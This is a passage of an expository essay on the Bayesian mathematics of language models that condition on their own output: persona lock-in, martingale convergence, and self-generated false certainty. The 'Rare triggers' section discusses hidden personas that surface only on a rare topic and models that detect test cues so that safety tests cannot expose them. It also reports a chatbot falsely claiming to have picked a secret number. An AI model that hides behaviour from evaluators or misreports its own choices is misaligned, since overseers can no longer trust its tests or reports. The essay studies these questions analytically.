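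The draws are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a sequence doesn't depend on its order. Someone who saw only draws 501 to 510 would therefore learn exactly as much about the final share as someone who saw only draws 1 to 10. The early draws still matter most because they come when little else is known, and by the 501st draw the composition has mostly settled.

With a short list of personas, the effect of a message depends on the current weights, not on how many messages came before it. A polite message adds 0.81 to the steady persona's log-odds whether it is the first or the hundredth. Most runs become hard to shift because one persona's weight gets close to 1. But a run that is back at a weight of 0.70 after a hundred messages is as easy to shift as it was at the start, while an urn with a hundred extra balls is harder to shift.

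### Reading the hidden parameter off a finished run

Anyone who watches the urn for long enough can find its limiting composition by counting. Fong and colleagues turned this into a general method of statistical inference, the martingale posterior. A statistician ordinarily computes a posterior for the unknown parameter from a prior and a model of the data. In their method, the statistician needs only a rule for forecasting the next observation. A computer extends the real data with observations sampled from this rule, and repeats the process many times, as in their simulation with ten measurements. Each extended dataset gives an estimate, and the distribution of these estimates is the martingale posterior. It coincides with the ordinary posterior when the forecasting rule is an ordinary Bayesian one.

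The method treats uncertainty about a parameter as uncertainty about the missing observations. Fong and colleagues require the forecasts to converge as the simulated data accumulate. They also require the expected limit to equal the forecast from the real data alone, so that the simulation adds no information. Forecasts that form a martingale meet both requirements.

The simplest example is Pólya's urn. If seven of ten patients recovered, the urn starts with seven red balls for the recoveries and three blue balls for the failures. Over many runs, the final share of red follows Beta(7, 3), which gives a 91% probability that the underlying recovery rate is above one half. Statisticians call this procedure the Bayesian bootstrap. The ordinary bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, also draws from the observed data with replacement, but it never adds a ball, so earlier draws have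 no effect on later ones.

Ng, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *TabMGP*, stress that the martingale property is sufficient but not necessary for a limit to exist. For example, in the urn that always ends at one half, the share of red converges but is not a martingale. So even if a model's runs settle down, the model may not keep the expected odds between personas constant.

In the messaging example, we can identify the persona in a long run by counting polite messages. The share will be close to 90% in about 70% of runs and close to 40% in the rest. The right thing to count depends on how the personas differ. Two personas might each be polite half the time, with one alternating between polite and rude and the other keeping the same tone for long stretches. We would then have to count how often the tone changes, because the share of polite messages would be the same for both. Aswadi and colleagues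 similarly count the transitions between symbols in each finished run from transformers trained on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before.

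## When does a run settle on one persona, how fast, and on which?

A persona's posterior weight can rise and fall many times early in a run, but with probability 1 it converges to a limit. This follows from Doob's martingale convergence theorem, which applies to any martingale that stays between two fixed numbers. The weight stays between 0 and 1, and it is a martingale when the predictor conditions on its own output. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) draws the same conclusion for the weight of every component in Bayesian mixtures in general. If the personas can be told apart, the limit is 0 or 1, and the probability that it is 1 equals the persona's prior weight.

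### Why the weights stop moving

Suppose we stop a run as soon as the surly persona's weight reaches 0.9, or after n messages if it never does. A stopping rule of this kind leaves the expected weight at its starting value of 0.3. The runs that reached 0.9 each contribute at least 0.9 to that average, and the others contribute at least zero. So at most 0.3/0.9 of the runs, or a third, can have reached it. The bound is the same for every n, so it also holds for runs of unlimited length. For a persona with current weight w and any higher level c,

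P(the weight ever reaches c) ≤ w / c.

This is the maximal inequality. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009) credits it to Jean Ville, whose 1939 thesis introduced martingales into probability theory. Ville imagined a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against a hypothesis at the odds the hypothesis implies. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler's chance of ever holding c dollars is at most 1/c. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) gives the version that applies to weights, which allows any starting value.

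The same bound implies that the weight converges. If it kept swinging forever, it would have to fall to some lower level, say 0.4, and climb back to some higher one, say 0.6, infinitely often. From 0.4 or below, the chance of ever reaching 0.6 is at most 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The chance of ten such climbs is therefore at most (2/3)¹⁰, which is under 2%, and the chance of infinitely many is zero. The same argument applies to any two levels, so the weight approaches a single value with probability one.

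The theorem doesn't determine which value the probabilities converge to. *From Drift to Coherence* applies it to the probabilities a language model gives to the options of a multiple-choice question as it answers the question repeatedly. If those probabilities form a martingale, they must converge, but they could converge to 60% on one option and 40% on another, much as the share of red balls in Pólya's urn can converge to any value between 0 and 1.

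### Where they stop, and how often

Two personas can be told apart if some test of the infinite text would identify the writer without error. For the steady and surly personas, one such test is whether the long-run share of polite messages is above 65%. By the law of large numbers, the steady persona passes with probability 1 and the surly one with probability 0. No finite text is enough to identify the writer with certainty, because either persona could write any finite series of polite and rude messages. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point with two coins, one that lands heads a third of the time and one that lands heads two thirds of the time.

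Such a test forces the weights to 0 or 1. Suppose again that somebody drew the persona at the start and kept it, so that the steady persona's posterior is the probability that it was the one drawn. Adding up its limiting weight over the runs that fail the test, with each run counted by its probability, gives the probability that the steady persona was drawn and its text failed, which is 0.7 × 0 = 0. Weights are never negative, so the limit must be zero in all of these runs, apart from exceptions of total probability zero. *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade* (2025) proves this step as a lemma. The same argument shows that the surly persona's limit is zero in every run that passes, which leaves the steady persona at 1.

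*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) divides its proof in the same way. It uses martingale theory to prove convergence and a separate condition, that infinite data would reveal the hidden parameter, to identify the limit.

The odds take one more line. Let W be the limit of the steady persona's weight. The expected weight is 0.7 after any number of messages, and since weights can't leave the range from 0 to 1, the expected limit is 0.7 too. So

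0.7 = E[W] = 1 · P(W = 1) + 0 · P(W = 0) = P(W = 1).

Exactly 70% of runs settle on the steady persona and 30% on the surly one. If there are more personas and all of them can be told apart, a run settles on persona k with probability wₖ.

The expected value of an unbounded quantity can stay constant while the quantity itself moves away from that value in every run. One example is the surly persona's probability for a text divided by the steady persona's, when the steady persona writes the text. The expected value of this likelihood ratio is exactly 1 at every length, yet the ratio goes to zero in every run. After 40 messages a typical ratio is about 3 in 10 billion, and extremely rare texts with enormous ratios keep the average at 1. A persona's weight can't behave this way because it can't exceed 1.

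A single chance rude message can tip a run toward the surly persona, but such runs don't raise the persona's overall share above its prior weight. A quarter of runs open with a rude message, and 72% of those settle on the surly persona, compared with 16% of the runs that open politely. The overall share is therefore 0.25 × 72% + 0.75 × 16% = 30%, which is the surly persona's prior weight.

At any point in a run, then, a persona's weight is also the probability that the run will settle on it. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, prove that an exact forecast of whether a reasoning model's final answer will be correct is a martingale too. One of their experiments shows that the latest text can be a poor guide to how a run ends. At 90 points where a model had the right answer, they inserted a sentence into its reasoning that announced a wrong one. The model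 was right in only 32.2% of cases when forced to answer at once, but in 93.6% when allowed to continue, against 94.4% without the insertion. Similarly, in the messaging example, if the steady persona's weight is 0.99 late in a run, one rude message lowers it only to 0.94.

### How many messages it takes

Each message multiplies the odds between the two personas by its likelihood ratio, which adds 0.81 to the steady persona's log-odds if the message is polite and subtracts 1.79 if it is rude. On a run that the steady persona writes, the average change per message is

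0.9 × 0.81 − 0.1 × 1.79 = +0.55,

and on a surly run it is

0.4 × 0.81 − 0.6 × 1.79 = −0.75.

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The two sizes, 0.55 and 0.75, are the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the personas' habits, one from steady to surly and the other from surly to steady. They differ because a rude message is stronger evidence than a polite one, and surly runs contain more rude messages. By the law of large numbers, the log-odds grow roughly in proportion to the number of messages, so the losing persona's odds shrink exponentially.

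If two personas start with equal weights and the text favours one by a likelihood ratio of L, the other has a posterior of 1/(L + 1) (Vovk, 2024, *The power of forgetting in statistical hypothesis testing*). So 99% confidence takes odds of 99 to 1, or log-odds of about 4.6. With a prior weight of 0.7, the steady persona starts at log-odds of 0.85 and needs another 3.75 nats, which takes about 6.8 messages at 0.55 nats per message. The surly persona starts at −0.85 and needs 5.44 nats, which takes about 7.3 messages at 0.75 nats per message. The true averages are a little higher, 7.4 and 8.3, because the last message usually overshoots the threshold. Many steady runs are quicker, and 59% of them open with five polite messages, which is enough to reach 99%. Each further factor of ten in the odds takes about four more messages on a steady run and three on a surly one.

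| Messages written | Steady persona at 99% or more | Surly persona at 99% or more | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 10% | 48% |
| 10 | 52% | 19% | 29% |
| 20 | 67% | 28% | 5% |
| 40 | 70% | 30% | 0.06% |

A persona's prior weight greatly affects how often runs settle on it but has little effect on how long they take to do so. If the surly persona started at a probability of one in a thousand, one run in a thousand would settle on it. Those runs would need about 15 messages to bring its probability to 99%, only twice as many as if it had started at 0.3.

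Sometimes the wrong persona takes the lead first. For the surly persona to reach 0.9 on a run that the steady one writes, the likelihood ratio must climb to 21. By the maximal inequality, this happens in at most 1 of 21 such runs, or 4.8%, and the true figure is 2.3%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) notes that the true probability can be appreciably smaller than the bound, because the bound has to hold for every stopping time. Counting all runs, the surly persona reaches 0.9 in 31.6%, close to the limit of a third, and 95% of those runs settle on it. A persona with a weight of 0.9 or slightly more should be the right one in about 90% of runs or slightly more.

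*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* uses the same divergences to show when a prompt of worked examples will identify one hidden concept. Its distinguishability condition requires the divergence between the right concept and each wrong one, summed over the tokens of an example, to exceed certain error terms. These errors arise because a prompt made of separate examples doesn't resemble the training text. If the condition holds, every wrong concept's likelihood falls exponentially relative to the right one's. An ideal predictor that conditions on its own output has no such mismatch, so any divergence that recurs message after message, however small, is enough for the run to settle on one persona. Smaller divergences take longer, and at 0.01 nats per message, getting from even odds to 99% would take about 460 messages.

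### Personas that never fully separate

Lock-in fails most simply when two personas behave identically. If the steady persona's weight of 0.7 is split between two identical copies, with 0.4 for one and 0.3 for the other, no message can change the ratio between them. In 70% of runs the surly persona's weight goes to zero, and the copies end with weights of 4/7 and 3/7. This doesn't affect the text, since both copies would write the same things.

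Personas with different habits can also fail to separate, if the differences run out too soon. Imagine a loyal persona that never deviates from some pattern, and a fickle one that may deviate once. If the fickle persona hasn't deviated before step t, it does so at step t with probability 1/(t + 1)², which is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second and 1/16 at the third. Its chance of getting through n steps without deviating is

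(1 − 1/4) · (1 − 1/9) · … · (1 − 1/(n + 1)²) = (n + 2) / (2(n + 1)),

which falls towards one half. So half the time, the fickle persona never deviates at all.

Start with even weights. A deviation identifies the fickle persona at once and sends the loyal one's weight to zero, which happens in 1/2 × 1/2, or a quarter, of runs. In the other three quarters, each uneventful step is slight evidence of loyalty. The loyal persona's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.571 after one step, 0.647 after ten and 0.664 after a hundred. Its limit is

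0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3.

The loyal persona's limiting probability still averages 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 over all runs, as the martingale property requires. Doob's theorem also holds, but the limit is never 1. No test of the infinite text could raise it to 1, because the loyal persona always writes a text without deviations and the fickle one does so half the time.

The predictor does become certain about the text. After a hundred steps without a deviation, it gives a probability of only about 0.3% to any later deviation, and that probability goes to zero as the run continues. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* discusses the analogous hypothesis that all ravens are black, which one white raven would refute but no finite number of black ones can prove. In those terms, the predictor here ends up sure that every raven in the run will be black, while keeping a one-third weight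 on a source that might have produced a white one. *The Bounded Bayesian* (2013) proves more generally that a wrong model can keep a positive weight in the limit only if its predictions come to agree with the true model's.

If the fickle persona's chance of deviating fell more slowly, as 1/(t + 1), it would eventually deviate with probability 1. After n steps without a deviation, the loyal persona's weight would be (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 99% at step 98 and approaches 1. Runs would again lock in to one persona, half of them to each.

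The overlap of two personas' habits, Σₓ √(p(x) · q(x)), measures how much they differ at one step. It equals 1 if the habits are identical and is smaller otherwise. For the steady and surly personas it is √(0.9 × 0.4) + √(0.1 × 0.6) = 0.845. When messages are independent, each one multiplies the average of √(w(1 − w)) across runs by this overlap, because the factor 1/P(x | h) in Bayes' rule cancels, as it did in the proof of the martingale property. The average starts at 0.458 and falls to 0.0005 after 40 messages, so w must be near 0 or 1 in almost every run. But if the overlaps approach 1 so fast that their product stays above zero, the average also stays above zero, and some runs never settle. This happens with the loyal and fickle personas, whose overlaps have a product of √(1/2), or 0.71.

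Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 that if two sources produce each piece of text independently and allow the same pieces at every step, either some test separates them perfectly or every infinite text leaves both possible. Personas' predictions usually depend on the earlier text, and for that case *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2007) cites a 1977 criterion by Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev. It adds up the differences between two personas' predictions along the actual text, which separates them if and only if the sum is infinite.

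An urn with one ball of each colour fails to lock in for a different reason. Its possible compositions form a continuum, and each has a prior weight of zero.

### Rare triggers

Suppose two personas behave alike except when a certain topic comes up, which happens in one message in a million, whichever persona is writing. The hidden persona, the one that reacts differently, starts with a weight of 0.3. Until the topic appears, every message has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the weight stays at exactly 0.3. Unlike with the fickle persona, good behaviour is no evidence against the hidden one, because both personas were certain to behave well before then. In a run of 10,000 messages, there is a 99% chance that the topic never appears. If it does appear and the reaction is unmistakable, the weight jumps to 1 with probability 0.3 or to 0 with probability 0.7.

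An endless run would therefore settle, with the usual odds, after about a million messages on average. If only an outside writer could raise the topic, a self-generated run would never settle. We can't infer the hidden persona's prior weight from either case, and that weight matters a great deal in the dispute over whether chatbots contain badly behaved personas.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a related result, that safety tests can't distinguish between two hypotheses about a model if both imply the same behaviour in every situation tested, even if they imply different behaviour elsewhere. The theorem assumes a finite set of test situations and a model that can detect cues that it is being tested, and the paper says the theorem isn't a universal impossibility result. Testers can avoid the problem if they can raise the rare topic themselves, since one well-chosen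 message may then provide more evidence than a million ordinary ones.

### Personas that change over time

A persona's habits may depend on the history, so "polite for fifty messages, then rude" counts as a single persona, and the theorem covers it. Whether a run settles on one persona depends on when the personas differ. If two personas open differently and then write identically, their weights change once, at the opening, and then stay fixed. If the first persona opens formally 80% of the time, the second does so 20% of the time, and they start with even weights, then the first persona's weight stays at 0.8 forever in half the runs and at 0.2 in the other half.

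The predictor's probability for a passing mood behaves differently. Suppose one writer alternates between a steady mood and a surly one, with a 1% chance of switching after each message. If the predictor gives the steady mood a probability of 0.7 now, its expected probability for a steady mood at the next message is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696. This probability is not a martingale, because it drifts towards one half on average. It never exceeds 0.99, and it never locks in. In the proof, a persona writes the whole text, so the moody writer is a persona but the individual moods are not. The predictor's weight on the moody writer, as against a writer who is always steady, does converge to 0 or 1.

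In long conversations with real chatbots, an assigned character tends to fade. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that, over dialogues of up to about a hundred rounds, wording typical of the character became rarer and wording typical of the model's default voice became more common. The paper suggests that the growing dialogue dilutes the effect of the initial character description. With an ideal predictor and a fixed character, the character would instead get stronger, because every line in character would be further evidence for it. A mixture that includes characters who drift back to the default voice could produce the fading, and so could a network that gives too little weight to distant text. The dialogues also contained the other party's messages, which can shift the odds between personas in a way that self-generated text can't.

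## What do an outside observer's odds do?

Someone reading a run as the predictor writes it may want to know which persona the run will settle on, what the predictor's prior weights are, or how the predictor will behave in a new run. These questions are easy to confuse because reading further seems to help answer all of them. A few dozen messages are usually enough to identify the persona, but even an endless run is weak evidence about the prior weights.

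### Which persona will this run settle on?

Before reading any output, an observer who knows the personas' habits and the prior weights gives the steady persona odds of 70 to 30, whether or not somebody drew a persona beforehand. If somebody did, 0.7 is the probability that they drew the steady one. If nobody did and the predictor is conditioning on its own output, 0.7 is the probability that the run will settle on the steady one.

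The observer reaches the same posterior as the predictor because both apply Bayes' rule to the same text with the same starting weights. After a polite first message both are at 0.84, and after a rude one both are at 0.28. An observer who started from even weights would be at 0.69 after the polite message. Their log-odds would stay 0.85 below the predictor's, since each message moves both by the same amount, but the gap in probability would shrink toward zero as the run settles on one persona.

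After two polite messages, the predictor's weight on the steady persona is 0.92. An observer who has read both messages gains no further evidence about the persona by learning this number, because the posterior depends only on the text and the weight is 0.92 in every run that opens with two polite messages. The same holds for a standard language model with fixed parameters, where the tokens so far determine the model's state, as Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. An observer who counted the predictor's confidence as further evidence, as strong as the two messages themselves, would put the probability of the steady persona at 98%, but only 92% of runs that open this way settle on it.

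The number would help someone who hadn't read the messages, because it sums up everything in them that bears on where the run will end.

### A thousand runs, explained two ways

Let the predictor write 1,000 separate runs, each long enough to settle. About 700 will end with the steady persona and 300 with the surly one. Chance moves the first figure by 14.5 on average (its standard deviation), so it will fall between 672 and 728 about 95% of the time. Sorting the runs by their first message gives these expected numbers:

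| | Settles on the steady persona | Settles on the surly persona | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens politely | 630 | 120 | 750 |
| Opens rudely | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The table's four numbers are the same whether the persona emerges during the run or somebody fixes it at the start. If it emerges during the run, we would naturally read the table by rows. The predictor opens politely in 75% of runs, and 84% of those settle on the steady persona. If somebody fixes it at the start, we would naturally read by columns. They pick the steady persona for 700 runs, and it opens politely in 90% of them.

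The two procedures also give every complete text the same probability. Any statistical test based only on the texts, however many runs it uses, therefore returns the verdict "fixed at the start" equally often for both procedures. If it detects 95% of the cases in which someone fixed the personas, it also raises a false alarm in 95% of the cases in which nobody did.

The general reason is that a rule for predicting each next observation fixes the probabilities of whole sequences (Fortini and Petrone, 2024, *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*). In the paper's example of de Finetti's theorem, an urn has fixed but unknown contents. Although nobody picked the contents at random, exchangeable draws from the urn have the same probabilities as if an experimenter had first done so.

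Accident researchers faced this problem a century ago. Some people have many more accidents than others, and one explanation is that each accident makes the next more likely, as in Pólya's urn. In 1920 Greenwood and Yule proposed instead that each person has a constant risk and that the risks differ between people. Coly, Yao and colleagues (2016) recount in *Distributions to model overdispersed count data* how the two approaches arrived at the same distribution of accidents. Feller concluded in *On the Theory of Stochastic Processes, with Particular Reference to Applications* that none of the distributions then in use could show that a phenomenon was contagious. He also gave the example of football, where goals cluster in some games either because each goal makes another more likely or because some teams are better. He guessed that the truth was a combination of the two.

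Researchers can sometimes separate such explanations. *Emergent contagion complexity* (Landry, 2026) shows that a population following a mixture of simple contagion rules can appear to follow a single complicated one, and offers a way to use data over time to tell the two apart. No such method can separate our two procedures, because they predict the same data.

A statement inside the run about its own origins doesn't help an observer tell the two procedures apart either. If the steady persona sometimes writes "I have been the same person all along", both procedures will produce that sentence equally often. Chatbots make comparable claims. In five number-guessing games described in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026), ChatGPT claimed every time to have picked a secret number, and in four of them it made one up when the player asked for it. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026),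 which uses twenty questions to teach students about language models, compares the chatbot's game to the physicist John Wheeler's version, in which there is no object at the start and one emerges from the questions.

### Rewinding a run

An observer who can rewind the predictor, as well as read its output, can tell whether a hidden note fixes the persona. The observer returns to the point just after a polite first message and generates two new continuations. Both settle on the same persona if a note fixes it, but they settle on different personas 27% of the time (2 × 0.84 × 0.16) if nothing does. Rewinding to an early point works best, because once the steady persona's weight has reached 0.99, the continuations settle on different personas only 2% of the time.

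Shanahan and colleagues propose a test of this kind for the game of twenty questions. The player has the chatbot regenerate its final answer. Shkolnikov describes a stricter version. The model is asked to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10, and until the final question it always writes its most probable token, so every game reaches that question in an identical state. Only the answer is drawn at random. If the answers differ between games, the difference can't come from a choice the model made earlier. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of taking a later report as proof of an earlier choice.

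The distinction affects how to read an experiment in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The experimenters had models secretly choose one of ten candidates and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they copied the dialogue and asked in the copy which candidate the model had chosen. When the candidates were numbers, GPT-4o's answer changed in 43% of turns and at least once in every game, even with random sampling turned off. Luo and colleagues conclude that the model's internal goal drifts. Shkolnikov objects that asking the question changes the model's state, so the answer shows what the model favours once asked, and the model may have had no goal that could drift.

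The objection is sound, but the changes are still evidence against the idea that the model fixed a number at the start and reported it faithfully. They are also roughly what a mixture would produce. In the messaging example, if the first message was rude, an observer who asked which persona was more probable would get the answer "steady" before that message and "surly" after it, without anyone having revised a choice.

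### What one run reveals about the prior weights

Now suppose that the observer knows the personas' habits but not the prior weights, and wants to work them out from a run. If the steady persona's prior weight is w, the probability of a text is

w · p(text | steady) + (1 − w) · p(text | surly).

Compare two hypotheses, that w is 0.9 and that w is 0.3. Write L for the likelihood ratio between the personas, the number of times more probable the text is if the steady persona wrote it. The text then favours the hypothesis of 0.9 over that of 0.3 by a factor of

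(0.9 · L + 0.1) / (0.3 · L + 0.7).

After one polite message, L is 2.25 and the factor is 1.55. After five polite messages in a row, L is 58 and the factor is 2.89. After ten, L is over 3,300, so the run has almost certainly settled on the steady persona, but the factor is still just under 0.9/0.3 = 3, its upper limit for a run of any length.

An observer can learn about the weights from the text only by learning about the persona, which is a single draw from those weights. Even an observer who knew the persona for certain would learn no more about the weights than someone learns about an urn of unknown composition by seeing one ball drawn from it. Fortini and Petrone make the corresponding point that someone who saw an entire infinite sequence would learn which source it came from, but that source is only one draw from the prior.

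If the observer initially considers every value of w from 0 to 1 equally plausible, then after one run settles on the steady persona, there is a 95% probability that w lies between 0.16 and 0.99. To estimate w to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the observer would need about 320 settled runs. This is why Aswadi and colleagues generate many independent runs to recover what a trained transformer has learned. For a rare persona with a prior weight of one in a thousand, the observer would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one settle on it.

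An observer who can see the predictor's probabilities as well as its text can work out the weights without any runs. The chance that the first message is polite is 0.4 + 0.5w, so a forecast of 75% gives w = 0.7. The forecast is therefore very informative to an observer who doesn't know the weights, although it adds nothing for someone who already knows them and has read the text. This method requires exact knowledge of the personas' habits, which nobody has for a commercial language model.

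### What happens in a fresh run

A fresh run starts from the prior weights because it doesn't include the text that changed the predictor's posterior in the earlier run. Suppose a run has opened with ten polite messages. Its eleventh message will be polite with probability 90%, and the run will almost certainly settle on the steady persona. A fresh run will open with a polite message with probability 75% and settle on the steady persona with probability 70%. The fresh run's probabilities would be the same if the earlier run had settled on the surly persona, or if a hundred runs in a row had done so.

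Pasting the old transcript into the new run's prompt would carry over its evidence. The new run would start from the posterior given that transcript, so it would continue the old run.

An observer who doesn't know the weights can still use past runs to forecast the next one. If they start by treating every value of the predictor's prior weight w as equally plausible, they would put the chance that a fresh run settles on the steady persona at 1/2. After one steady run they would put it at 2/3, and after two at 3/4. These are also the chances of drawing red from the original Pólya's urn after drawing one red ball and after drawing two. The observer's forecast changes because they are learning about w, which stays at 0.7 throughout.

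### Different runs, same odds

Self-conditioning changes individual runs but not the odds an observer assigns before reading any output. As a run goes on, the sampled text determines which persona it settles on. The probability that it settles on a given persona, calculated before the run begins, equals that persona's prior weight. An observer who reads along will see their odds change.

It would be a mistake to conclude that self-conditioning has no effect. Compared with drawing a persona once and keeping it, it makes no difference to the texts. But it does make a difference compared with a predictor that never updates and keeps to the constant 75% forecast. In this example self-conditioning leaves the chance of politeness at 75% for any given position in the run, whether the first message or the thousandth, but it makes the messages within a run resemble each other. Here are the expected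 results for 1,000 runs of ten messages:

| Polite messages out of ten | Runs with self-conditioning | Runs without updating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 244 | 56 |
| 9 | 272 | 188 |
| 8 | 139 | 282 |
| 7 | 53 | 250 |
| 6 | 41 | 146 |
| 5 or fewer | 251 | 78 |

Both columns average 7.5 polite messages per run. Without updating, more than half the runs have seven or eight. With self-conditioning, only 19% do, and entirely polite runs are more than four times as common. Coly and colleagues describe the same pattern in overdispersed counts, which have more extreme values and fewer intermediate ones.

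Two messages from the same self-conditioned run also differ in tone less often, 27% of the time against 37.5% for two messages written without updating. The correlation between their tones is 0.28, the difference between the chance of a polite message after a polite one (82%) and after a rude one (54%). For these personas, the correlation is the same between neighbouring messages as between the first and the thousandth, because it comes from the persona that all the messages share.

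If n messages each have probability p of being polite and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the number of polite ones is

n · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1) · ρ].

For ten messages without updating, ρ is zero and the variance in the number of polite messages is 1.875. Self-conditioning multiplies the variance by 3.52, to 6.6, which raises the standard deviation from 1.4 messages to 2.6. The variance formula used here is equivalent to Feller's for Pólya's urn. An urn that starts 75% red and gains 39% of its original number of balls at each draw would match both the average and the variance of the number of polite messages. However, its final shares of red would spread over the whole range from 0 to 100% instead of clustering at 90% and 40%.

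Any estimate of the predictor's overall politeness from a single run should allow for this correlation. Ten messages from one run give only as precise an estimate as 2.8 messages from separate runs. However long the run continues, the equivalent number of messages from separate runs never exceeds 3.6.

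## Is the predictor deceived when it treats its own words as evidence?

In the messaging example, the predictor writes a polite message and then raises the steady persona's weight from 0.70 to 0.84, as if it had learned something. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the weight is meant to measure. As a forecast of the persona the run will settle on, 0.84 is correct. But personas can also differ in what they know about the world, and then a predictor can become certain of a fact it had no way of learning.

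### Which persona is writing?

When a run begins, there is no fact yet about which persona is writing. The predictor's conclusion comes true because the predictor goes on to write as the persona it inferred. Similarly, a key is under the mat in a story because the storyteller writes that it is.

A predictor that did not count its own messages as evidence would do worse here, because it would stay at the 75% forecast and write like neither persona. If one persona wrote in French and the other in English, the predictor could switch languages from one sentence to the next.

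The conclusion comes true only if the predictor's later text follows the probabilities it is forecasting with. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where it doesn't. In a game of three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, and its users then ask it for a winner's moves. Only a third of the winners opened with a diamond, because most players who did so later played a heart and lost. The model therefore opens with a heart two times out of three, forecasting its own later moves as if an average player were going to make them. But if it had opened with a diamond, it would have played two more and won.

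Suppose that before the run begins, somebody writes the name of a persona on a card, and that the card has no influence on the run. The predictor's text is then no evidence about which name is on the card, however close to 1 a persona's weight gets.

### A prize in one of two boxes

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in the left or the right box. A predictor has learned from records of experts who knew where the prize was and always chose the correct box, but the records don't show how they knew. The personas here are an expert who knows the prize is on the left and another who knows it is on the right, each with a weight of 0.5.

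The predictor now writes the expert's part itself, and it samples "left". Only the first expert would write that, so Bayes' rule raises that expert's weight to 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 = 1. In the records, "left" was always followed by a prize on the left, so the predictor now gives probability 1 to the prize being there. But it picked the word by chance, and the prize is on the left in only half of such runs.

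The martingale property still holds. The predictor's probability for the left box goes to 1 half the time and to 0 half the time, for an average of 0.5, so a test of that property would find nothing wrong. The error appears only when we compare the text with the boxes. Here are the expected results for 1,000 runs:

| | According to the predictor's probabilities | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "left", prize on the left | 500 | 250 |
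| Writes "left", prize on the right | 0 | 250 |
| Writes "right", prize on the left | 0 | 250 |
| Writes "right", prize on the right | 500 | 250 |

An observer who knows that the predictor never saw inside the boxes keeps the odds on the prize at 50 to 50 throughout. The observer and the predictor both expect the rest of the run to read like the work of someone who knows that the prize is on the left, but only the predictor treats the text as evidence of where the prize is. In the training records, the position of the prize determined which expert's words appeared. In the run, chance determines whose words appear, so they no longer depend on the prize.

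The experts don't have to be perfect. If each statement is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, then one "left" brings the predictor to 90% and a second brings it to nearly 99%. If half the people in the records were only guessing and the rest were always right, one "left" brings it to 75%. The size of the error depends on how often people who write such sentences know what they are talking about, and in ordinary writing they often do. Douglas and colleagues imagine a language model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Most texts that name a paper's author name the right one, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

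### Treating one's own output as an intervention

Ortega and colleagues trace the error to a confounder, a hidden cause that two things share. The position of the prize influences both what an expert says and what is in the chosen box. Someone who hears an expert say "left" can therefore reason back from the word to the position, and from there to the contents of the box. A word that the predictor sampled without knowing the position doesn't support this inference. In the theory of causation, setting a quantity to a yourself is an intervention, written do(a), and it can have different consequences from observing that the quantity is a. Ortega and colleagues compare this to how the brain sends the sensory system a copy of each movement command, so that the system doesn't mistake the body's own movements for outside events.

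Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the predictor's output and o for what the world sends back. The ordinary update is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a),

where ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. The corrected update is

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The corrected update drops P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have produced a. So after the predictor writes "left", the probability that the prize is on the left stays at 0.5 until someone opens a box. If the left box is opened and holds a frog, the corrected update gives probability 1 to the prize being on the right. The ordinary update is undefined in that case, because it had given the frog a probability of zero.

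In a longer exchange, the corrected update multiplies the probabilities of all the observations and leaves out those of the predictor's own outputs. To choose its next output, the predictor can draw a value of θ from the corrected posterior and do what an expert who knew that value would do. Ortega and Daniel Braun had proposed this procedure, the Bayesian control rule, earlier in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009).

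Whether the correction changes the answer depends on the order of cause and effect. If the predictor said "left" first and somebody then put the prize in the left box, the word would determine where the prize is, and Ortega and colleagues show that the intervention formula then gives the same answer as ordinary conditioning. The persona question has this order, because the text comes first and determines which persona the run settles on.

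The two updates lead to very different behaviour when the predictor gets feedback. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25% of the time. The experts know which machine is best, and they play it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Under the ordinary update, playing machine 3 multiplies the odds that it is the best, compared with any one other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If it doesn't pay out, those odds fall by a factor of 3, so even a losing play doubles them overall.

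In one simulated run with the ordinary update, machine 1 was the best, but the predictor played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only five times. Under the ordinary update, this record favours machine 3 over machine 1 by about 31 billion to one. Under the corrected update, which leaves out the factors of 6, it favours machine 1 by about 20,000 to one. Ortega and colleagues print three runs of each kind. Only one of the ordinary runs settled on the best machine, while all three corrected runs played it in at least four of the last five rounds.

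### When ordinary conditioning does no harm

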